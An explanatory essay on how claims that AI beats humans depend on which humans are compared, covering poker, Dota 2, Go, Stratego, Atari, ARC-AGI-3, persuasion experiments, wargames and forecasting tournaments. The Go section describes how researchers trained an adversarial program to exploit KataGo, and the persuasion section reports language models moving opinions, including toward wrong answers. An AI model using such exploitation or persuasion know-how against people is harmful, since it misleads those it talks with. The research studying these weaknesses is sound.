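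Only 11 of the 33 players completed all 3,000 hands, and one of them finished after the deadline. Adjusted for luck, DeepStack won 486 mbb a hand over all 44,852 hands and 394 mbb a hand against the players who finished. The published results for each player imply that the 22 who stopped early lost about 742 mbb a hand, almost as much as if they had folded every time. Losing players had little chance of a prize, so dropout left a group of finishers considerably stronger than the entrants as a whole. Even so, two finishers lost about 1,000 mbb a hand, clearly more than they would have lost by folding every hand. Some of these professionals may have had little experience of the heads-up game or may not have tried very hard.

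Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, chose four players who specialized in this game. In January 2017 the four played 120,000 hands against the AI Libratus over 20 days. According to Communications of the ACM, two of them had also played in an earlier match in which humans beat Libratus's predecessor, Claudico. The organizers guaranteed each player $20,000 and divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Brown and Sandholm mention no dropouts. Libratus won by an average of 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand and finished ahead of each of the four players.

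Libratus changed during the match. Each day it recorded the bet sizes its opponents used most in the first betting round, and overnight it computed better responses to some of them. The humans had 20 days to look for weaknesses, but some of those they found were fixed by the next morning. The result applies to Libratus with its nightly updates, and a fixed copy might have done worse.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm invited only people who had won more than $1 million playing poker professionally to play against Pluribus. This requirement is harder to meet than describing oneself as a professional, though career winnings also depend on the stakes and on how long someone has played. Thirteen such players took part, including all four of Libratus's opponents. On each of 12 days, five available players faced one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands in total. They earned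 between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand. Because the line-up changed, a dropout rate would be meaningless, and the average player faced the AI for only about 3,800 hands.

In a separate test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. Pluribus won by an average of 32 mbb a hand.

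| AI | Who qualified | People | Hands | Pay | Dropout | AI's margin (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Self-described professionals | 33 | 44,852 | Prizes for the top three finishers | 22 of 33 | 486 |
| Libratus | Heads-up specialists | 4 | 120,000 | $20,000 each, plus a share of $120,000 | None mentioned | 147 |
| Pluribus (one copy) | Winners of over $1 million | 13 | 10,000 | $0.40 to $1.60 a hand | Line-up changed daily | 48 |

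These margins can't be used to rank the AIs. Pluribus played a different game from the other two, and DeepStack's margin could be larger than Libratus's entirely because of its opponents. The five players who did best against DeepStack lost an average of 142 mbb a hand, close to what Libratus won from its specialists, though choosing the five after the match flatters them slightly. Brown and Sandholm, DeepStack's rivals, pointed out that its opponents were not heads-up specialists, and the individual results are consistent with their criticism.

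### Why better opponents require more hands

A single hand of poker is mostly luck. The uncertainty in DeepStack's overall result implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds, or 24,000 mbb, per hand. The number of hands needed to distinguish a margin from zero with 95% confidence is roughly

hands = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)²

With swings as large as DeepStack's, it takes about 9,000 hands to rule out luck for a margin of 486 mbb a hand, and nearly 900,000 for a margin of 50 mbb. Stronger opponents reduce the margin, and halving the margin quadruples the number of hands needed, so a study that recruits better players without lengthening the match may be inconclusive. The humans who beat Claudico in 2015 won by 91 mbb a hand over 80,000 hands. Poker players considered this a huge victory, but with swings as large as DeepStack's, it would have taken about 270,000 hands to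 rule out luck.

The DeepStack and Pluribus studies therefore used AIVAT, a method that subtracts from each result an estimate of the effect of the cards and the AI's random choices. In the DeepStack study, it reduced the standard deviation by 85%. The number of hands needed for a given precision depends on the square of the standard deviation, so one adjusted hand provided as much information as about 44 unadjusted ones.

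The adjustment can change who appears to have won. Martin Sturc, the best of the players who finished their matches against DeepStack, ended 515 mbb a hand ahead in chips, with a margin of error of 575. After the adjustment he was 70 mbb a hand behind, with a margin of error of 119. DeepStack beat every finisher except him by a statistically significant amount.

Even with AIVAT, 10,000 hands were barely enough to show that Pluribus was winning. Its margin of 48 mbb had a standard error of 25, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and got a p-value of 0.028. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only luck were at work.) A two-tailed test would give about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test with five copies also favored Pluribus, with a p-value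 of 0.014, so Pluribus probably was the stronger player. The evidence for Libratus is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.0002, although that figure assumes that hands were independent of one another.

### OpenAI Five against the champions and the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The system supported only 17 of the game's 117 playable characters, and its developers had removed a few items. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that one match against champions could not show how the system would cope with everything that human players might try.

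After a professional called OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota 2 bot "unbeatable", visitors to a tournament played more than 1,000 games against it, using any tactics they liked. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes the three kinds of exploit they found. In one, the player lured dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell. OpenAI wanted to know to what extent OpenAI Five had similar weaknesses, so it let anyone play against the system from April 18 to 21. Before the event, Irpan (2019) predicted in a blog post that somebody would find a trick strategy that the system handled badly.

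OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. People often abandoned games they were losing, some as soon as both sides had chosen heroes, and OpenAI counted these games as wins. They make up 3,140 of the 7,215 wins, but excluding them lowers the win rate only to 99.0%. A more serious limitation is that the average team played just over two games, so the win rate mostly measures how OpenAI Five did against people who had little experience playing it.

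Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. One team won ten of them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and GamesBeat reported that the ten wins were consecutive. If humans had the same 0.6% chance of winning every game, such a streak would almost never happen. Even a team as good as OpenAI Five would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

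ONE Esports reported that the team with the long streak consistently used split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in several parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have kept it out of the situations it played best. Only three or four teams, depending on the press report, won three games in a row. Most of the people who beat the system were very good players, and 63% held Immortal, the game's top rank. However, they did not need to be better than OG if they had found a strategy OG had not tried.

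### Average strength and strength against a studied opponent

OpenAI Five's results depend on two properties that a single win rate can't distinguish. An AI's average strength is its expected result against a particular pool:

average strength = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the AI's expected result against the first opponent, w₁ is that opponent's share of the games, and so on through the pool. The AI's worst-case strength is its lowest expected result against any possible opponent, including one who has studied it.

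Suppose one team in a thousand knows a strategy that always beats the AI, and the AI beats every other team. If all teams play equally often, the AI wins 99.9% of its games. If that team then publishes its strategy and the others copy it, the AI's win rate can fall toward zero without any change in the AI.

Game theory can protect against this in some games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favor neither side. DeepStack and Libratus were designed to approximate such a strategy. In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm observed that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems with experience, and suggested that this may be because the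 systems' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies do not give the same protection in six-player poker, so the case for Pluribus rests on its results.

Even between programs, average results may not show large differences in worst-case strength. Moravčík and colleagues used local best response, a method that takes an AI's exact probabilities for every action and searches for profitable replies. Two older poker programs, Slumbot and Act1, were almost level when they played each other. But local best response won up to 4,020 mbb a hand from Slumbot and up to 3,302 from Act1, both more than four times what a player loses by always folding. It found no way to profit against DeepStack, although a more sophisticated search might.

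### The attack on KataGo

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its superhuman reputation came partly from beating ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for a way to beat KataGo without playing Go well in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

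Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

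KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best humans. Examining more positions helped only a little. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour even on an expensive home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo easily beats amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings could predict all three results.

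People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

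KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. Against one of the updated versions, the original adversary won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move. The second attack needed more computing power for each gain in win rate, so KataGo might eventually take too much computing power to exploit if it were trained much more on such positions.

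### Two Stratego systems with the same win rate

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Two AI systems had almost identical win rates, but against very different opponents.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches, or 84%, over two weeks in April 2022 on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego. Gravon's rules ensure that ranked players regularly meet opponents of similar strength, so DeepNash could not have built its rating on beginners alone. It ranked third, behind two people, on both the 2022 list and the all-time list, and its developers called this human expert level. With only 50 matches, the true win rate could be anywhere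 from about 71% to 92%.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their system, Ataraxos, mainly against one person, Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games over three weeks, for $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and the schedule gave him time to prepare between games. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. If the players had been equal, he would have lost at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 such series.

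With draws counted as half a win, Ataraxos's win rate was 85%, only one point above DeepNash's, but its result is much stronger evidence because of the opponent it faced. DeepNash had shown that it could beat most of the players it met on Gravon, while Ataraxos beat the most successful player in Stratego's history after giving him a chance to find its weaknesses. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had consulted on DeepNash, thought Ataraxos was at a large disadvantage because only its opponent could adapt. Sokota and colleagues say that DeepNash fell short of the best humans and that theirs is the first superhuman result in Stratego.

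But one opponent cannot represent every style of play. Sokota and colleagues let attendees at the 2025 world championship play 40 games against Ataraxos, which won 38. Its win rate rose from 85% to 95%, probably because these opponents were weaker and had less time to study the system. The researchers also built a version for Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. That version won all four 50-game series it played against three of the four top-ranked players.

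### Whether a later defeat undoes an earlier win

A developer could fairly reply that weaknesses found after long study do not change the results of games already played. OG lost to OpenAI Five, and the ring attack does not help a professional who plays ordinary Go against KataGo. Human champions also have weaknesses that their opponents prepare for. The attack on KataGo also took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, which few opponents would devote to a board game.

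The reply is much weaker when used to predict results against opponents who are free to prepare. The weakness in KataGo took a lot of work to find, but after that one person learned the method from game records and others soon repeated it. The players who beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row had no more than four days and did not train an adversary. A fixed program can lose to the same trick every time, whereas a human champion who lost to it would probably look out for it in the next game.

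Long matches can test whether a system has this problem, and some systems, including Ataraxos and the 2026 Generals.io system, have done well in them. Straka and colleagues calculated that the Generals.io system's record against Mithraaaa, one of its two strongest human opponents, would have a probability below one in 10¹⁴ if the two were equally strong. Its record against the other, shimatetsu, is less conclusive (p = 0.032).

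These records make it unlikely that either system has a weakness that one excellent player can find within weeks, but they are much weaker evidence against a flaw like KataGo's. Go enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with KataGo and used it to analyze their games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before their search found it. Training an adversary against Ataraxos or the Generals.io system would therefore be a harder test than another series against a champion.

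## Experiments with recruited novices and experts

Ladders and invited matches need people who already play the game. An unfamiliar puzzle, a typed argument or a simulated crisis usually has no ranked players, so researchers recruit people and decide how much practice, time and money they get. This control lets researchers compare an AI with several groups of people on the same task, but their choices also partly determine the human baseline.

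### Atari's human score and the world records

In the 2010s, a collection of old Atari video games became a standard test for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Researchers reported results as a human-normalized score, with a tester who had limited practice at each game as the human baseline:

human-normalized score = 100% × (AI − random play) / (tester − random play)

A system that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that equals the tester gets 100%. In 2020, Agent57's developers claimed superhuman performance after the system beat the tester in all 57 standard games.

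The tester was a weak standard for calling a system superhuman. Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, described the tester's baseline as a beginner's and put human world records for 58 games on the same scale, where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%. The median record was about 4,400%, while the median for Rainbow, a leading system of the time, was about 200%. In a game where both medians applied, Rainbow would be twice as far above random play as the tester but would cover only about 5% of the distance from random play to the record.

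*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) made the same objection after Agent57 and proposed world records as the new standard. But a record is the best attempt anyone has registered, while researchers usually report an AI's average over many attempts. Neither standard shows how an AI compares with an ordinary regular player, who would fall somewhere between the tester and the record.

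### ARC-AGI-3 and its first-time players

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched in March 2026. The player sees a colored grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes give no advantage. They have no human opponent and mainly test exploration and planning.

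*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) drew its human baseline from 486 members of the public who came to a testing center in San Francisco. ARC Prize wanted people who had never seen the games, so it did not use results from online visitors to an early preview for scoring, since some of them might have played anonymously before logging in. Participants at the center received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no practice beyond its easy first level. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

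The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this rule. A typical person solves far fewer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and 145 of those plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten testers who played one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The private games that determine official AI scores are harder, so people probably solve them less often.

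For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used. The reference is the median person in that ranking or, if the number is even, whichever of the middle two used more actions. Testers who never completed the level are left out, so this "median human" is close to the middle of all testers on easy levels and close to the top on hard ones. In the game that everyone solved, the reference is sixth out of ten. Two of 12 testers completed the last level of a game called sp80, so the reference there is second out of 12.

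An AI's score on a level is the square of its relative efficiency:

level score = (reference person's actions / AI's actions)²

If the reference person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the reference person. Someone who completes four levels of a five-level game can score at most 67%. Most of the human testers would therefore score well below 100%.

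ARC Prize originally used the second-best tester as the reference. It switched to the median on April 14 (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026), after finding that a lucky early choice could decide who had the lowest action count on a level. The switch and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. The model therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily.

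By November 2026, ARC Prize listed a score of 100% for GPT-6.2. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. The table combines ARC Prize's results with standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

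| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness is useful for comparing developers under equal conditions, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

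ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that AI now learns unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer actions than a typical member of the public. It is weaker evidence about people who are unusually good at such games, since ARC Prize did not look for any. The testers also earned money for solving games but not for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to avoid extra ones.

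The models may also not have been first-time players in the same sense. Developers can train a model on the public games and on thousands of imitations. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' number code for colors in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones by design, which reduces the benefit of such training but may not remove it.

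### Persuasion by paid participants

Persuasion research has often compared AI with whoever was available online. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to take a ten-question quiz. Quiz takers chatted with a human persuader, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or with nobody. For each question, the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

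Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude's lead was about 10 points when it argued for wrong answers and 3 points when it argued for right ones. Many people would have chosen the right answers anyway, which left less room for a difference.

The payments gave the humans a reason to try, but nobody selected them for persuasive skill, so the result supports a claim about motivated online workers, not skilled persuaders. Claude's influence also faded as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. Other studies have found AI to be as persuasive as humans or less persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of this variation to context.

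### Debate champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger pools of humans. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

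The weakest pool was a representative sample of British Prolific workers. A second pool was roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 workers who competed in a four-round tournament to change people's minds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

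| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was also more persuasive than the stronger pools, but its lead over them was smaller. It moved opinions about 2.7 times as far as random workers did and 1.6 times as far as elite debaters did. A study that compared AI only with random workers would have reported a much larger advantage than AI had over experts.

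Professional status was a poor guide to who would be the strongest opponents, as with DeepStack's self-described poker professionals. The canvassers did about as well as the selected workers, who had no professional training. The workers had qualified through their performance on the same task and had practiced it for about three hours, while the canvassers had no live practice with the chat system.

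Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who could match the AI. None of their 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9. Most persuaders had only about 8 to 25 conversations each, so the statistical model pulled extreme results toward the group average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were above the AI's at the usual significance threshold, fewer than chance would produce if every persuader had equaled the AI.

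### How much of the lead came from speed

Debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI averaged 294 words and began almost immediately. For the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

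Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length made a much larger difference. It then tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of these claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

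The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, but the AI still wrote about a quarter more words per conversation because its conversations were longer, averaging 6.4 turns to the debaters' 4.7. The rules also prevented people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with ready-made answers might do better than the debaters did.

Whether this undermines the claim that AI is more persuasive than experts depends on how the claim is used. The AI's speed should count in an estimate of what it could do in a text-based political campaign, since a real campaign would use that speed. The tie matters more for judging whether the AI chooses better arguments than a champion debater.

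The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers were tested on their own cause, though not necessarily in their usual setting.

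In September 2026, after a typical gap of ten months, the researchers surveyed participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### A guessing game in which the best answer depends on the pool

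In a persuasion experiment, the AI's lead is smaller when the human comparison group is more skilled. In some economic games, changing the group also changes which move is best.

In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thought one step ahead would guess 33. If everyone did that, the best guess would be 22, and so on. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) explains that the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but that real people do not play that way.

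*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) compares a 1995 laboratory experiment, run in groups of 15 to 18, with three newspaper contests. The average guess was 36.7 in the laboratory and 11.3 to 17.8 points lower in the newspapers. The last column of the table gives two-thirds of each average, ignoring the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

| Pool | Average guess | Best guess against this pool |
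|---|---|---|
| Laboratory groups | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| First newspaper contest | 25.4 | 17.0 |
| Second newspaper contest | 22.0 | 14.7 |
| Third newspaper contest | 18.9 | 12.6 |

An AI that always chose 0 would play the equilibrium strategy but probably lose in all four pools. An AI that guessed 24 would do very well in the laboratory and poorly in the third newspaper contest. Anyone calling either one "more strategic than humans" would need to say which humans they meant and whether the aim was to win or to match the theory. The newspaper readers had chosen to enter, and a newspaper contest usually allows more time to think, so they were not necessarily cleverer than the laboratory players.

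With only two players, 0 is the best answer whatever the opponent picks, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the smaller one. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) compared language models with 132 first-year students and 130 professionals who knew game theory, using results from an earlier experiment on this version. A student who meets the game for the first time has to work out the answer, while a professional may recognize it. The answer may also have been in a language model's training data, so the researchers disguised the game's description.

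Even "students" is an imprecise description of a comparison group. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) tested 72 students from outside the economics department, yet 43 had taken a mathematics module and five had seen the game or a similar one before. A sample of economics students would probably have included more people who knew the game's equilibrium.

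### Crisis simulations without a known right answer

The guessing game has a winner, whereas researchers running a simulated military crisis can record what experts choose but cannot check whether those choices would have prevented a war.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-round wargame with 21 possible actions, set in a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The differences also varied by model. When a model simulated a discussion among several players, the simulated players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds did not reproduce the effects of background on real people. Lamparth and colleagues advised against using such models for real decisions. The models tested are now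 several generations old, so the exact differences may no longer hold.

Agreement on half of the actions is hard to interpret without knowing how far experts agree among themselves. Suppose a share p of experts would choose a particular action. The chance that two randomly chosen experts make the same decision about it is

p² + (1 − p)²

If 90% of experts would choose the action, two experts agree 82% of the time. If experts are evenly split, two of them agree only half the time, so a model that agrees with a random expert half the time is no more unusual than another expert. A second group of experts playing the same game would therefore be a useful comparison.

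How to interpret a difference between the model's choices and the experts' also depends on the model's purpose. If officials want to predict how human leaders would behave, they should judge the model against expert choices and treat every systematic difference as an error. If they want advice, a difference could be a mistake by the model or by the experts, and agreement could be a mistake they share. The experiment can still show whether a model is more or less aggressive than the people it might advise, which is important to know before relying on it, but not whether it is better or worse than experts at managing a crisis.

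### Crowd workers who use AI

All these comparisons assume that the people in the human pool did the task themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned early on that crowd workers were using language models to write summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers did so on a summarizing task. Asking workers not to use the models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

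The problem now varies greatly between recruitment sites. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared responses to the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for small paid tasks. Its detection methods flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

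If a share c of the human sample gives the task to an AI as good as the one under test, the measured gap shrinks in proportion:

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap

If AI's true lead over people were 8 points, about its lead over random workers in the persuasion experiment, and AI wrote 8% of the supposedly human answers, the measured lead would fall to 7.4 points. If AI wrote 83.7% of them, the lead would fall to 1.3 points, and the researchers might conclude that AI and people were almost equal. Where AI is weaker, the same contamination would make people look worse than they are. AI-written answers also tend to resemble one another, so they can narrow the spread of scores in the human pool and change an AI's percentile even when the average stays the same.

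Both persuasion studies recruited through Prolific and took precautions against AI use. Liu and colleagues told participants that using AI or web search would lead to exclusion, while Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. Neither measure stops someone from reading an answer on a phone and typing it in. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) notes that some researchers have moved the work in-house. Testing people in person, as the ARC Prize Foundation did, makes hidden AI use much harder. But it cost the foundation more than $100 per participant and limited the pool to people who could get to San Francisco.

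## Forecasting tournaments where people and AI answer the same questions

Forecasts of real events are easier to judge than choices in a simulated crisis, because the outcome is known within weeks or months. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and AI systems give probabilities for the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The AI systems can't have learned the outcomes in training, because the events haven't happened yet. People and AI systems also forecast during the same period, whereas the benchmark ForecastBench still uses superforecasters' answers from 2024 as its human baseline.

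The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks every entrant individually. FutureEval is a separate series for AI forecasting programs, or bots. It includes a private match between a team of the best bots and ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy on the platform and clear explanations of their reasoning. In summer 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Cup, while the Pros and the bots nearly tied in the match.

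### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus scores forecasters against one another. A head-to-head score compares two of them. If an event happens, A's score against B, as Metaculus defines it, is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(A's probability / B's probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that A and B gave to that outcome instead. A peer score is a forecaster's average head-to-head score against everyone else who answered the question. Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens.

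| Forecaster | Probability | Head-to-head scores | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | +28.8 against Bob, +69.3 against Cat | +49.0 |
| Bob | 60% | −28.8 against Ann, +40.5 against Cat | +5.9 |
| Cat | 40% | −69.3 against Ann, −40.5 against Bob | −54.9 |

The peer scores add up to zero, so a score of zero means average accuracy for that group. If a fourth person joins and gives the event only 10%, Bob's peer score rises from 5.9 to 63.7 even though his forecast hasn't changed. His head-to-head score against Ann stays at −28.8. Peer scores, like percentiles, depend on who else enters, so scores from different tournaments aren't comparable.

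Because the score is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that happens, against an opponent who gives it 50%, loses 391 points on that question. Over a 99-question match, that loss lowers the average by about four points, more than the gap between the Pro and bot teams in either 2026 match.

### One rank and two percentiles in the Metaculus Cup

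Metaculus enters its own simple bots in the Cup. They search the internet for news, give a language model a prompt of about 30 lines, collect five forecasts and submit a combined one. In the Summer 2025 Cup, one running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 37th of all 551 entrants (top 7%) and also 37th of the 51 who had forecast more than 75% of the questions (top 73%). The next two Cups had the same pattern.

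| Cup | Model | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered more than 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 (top 7%) | 37th of 51 (top 73%) |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 (top 4%) | 23rd of 42 (top 55%) |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 (top 3%) | 33rd of 54 (top 61%) |

The bot's rank is the same every time, whether the pool includes all entrants or only regulars, the people who answered more than 75% of the questions. In Summer 2025, all 36 entrants above the bot were regulars, as were 14 of the 514 below it. Limiting the pool to regulars removed 500 entrants, all of whom had finished below the bot, so its rank did not change.

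The Cup ranks entrants by total points. Everyone starts at zero, and someone who answers only a few questions usually stays close to it. In a Cup of about fifty questions, a forecaster who averages 20 points on 12 of them finishes with 240, just behind one who averages 5 points on all 50 and finishes with 250. A bot answers nearly every question automatically, so it only has to be somewhat better than average to pass hundreds of people who answered a few questions and stopped.

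The two percentages can even move in opposite directions. Between the Fall 2025 and Spring 2026 Cups, the number of entrants roughly doubled, while the number of regulars rose only from 42 to 54. Metaculus's bot fell ten places. Its standing among all entrants nevertheless improved, from the top 4% to the top 3%, while its standing among regulars slipped from the top 55% to the top 61%. A newspaper could have used the first pair of figures to report progress and the second to report decline. (The bot also switched models between the two Cups, so neither pair follows a single system.)

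The regulars are the better pool for judging whether the bot could compete with people who took the contest seriously. But like Cicero's minimum-games filter, the cutoff also removes anyone who forecast very well on a third of the questions, and total points can't show how many such people there were. In FutureEval's spring 2026 bot tournament, at least two bots finished outside the top five on total points despite average scores that would have put them in it. Of the 297 scored questions, futuresearch answered 51 and finished 41st, while winstonBot answered 137 and finished 21st. Metaculus defends using totals by arguing that a high average from few questions may be luck and that totals encourage entrants to answer more.

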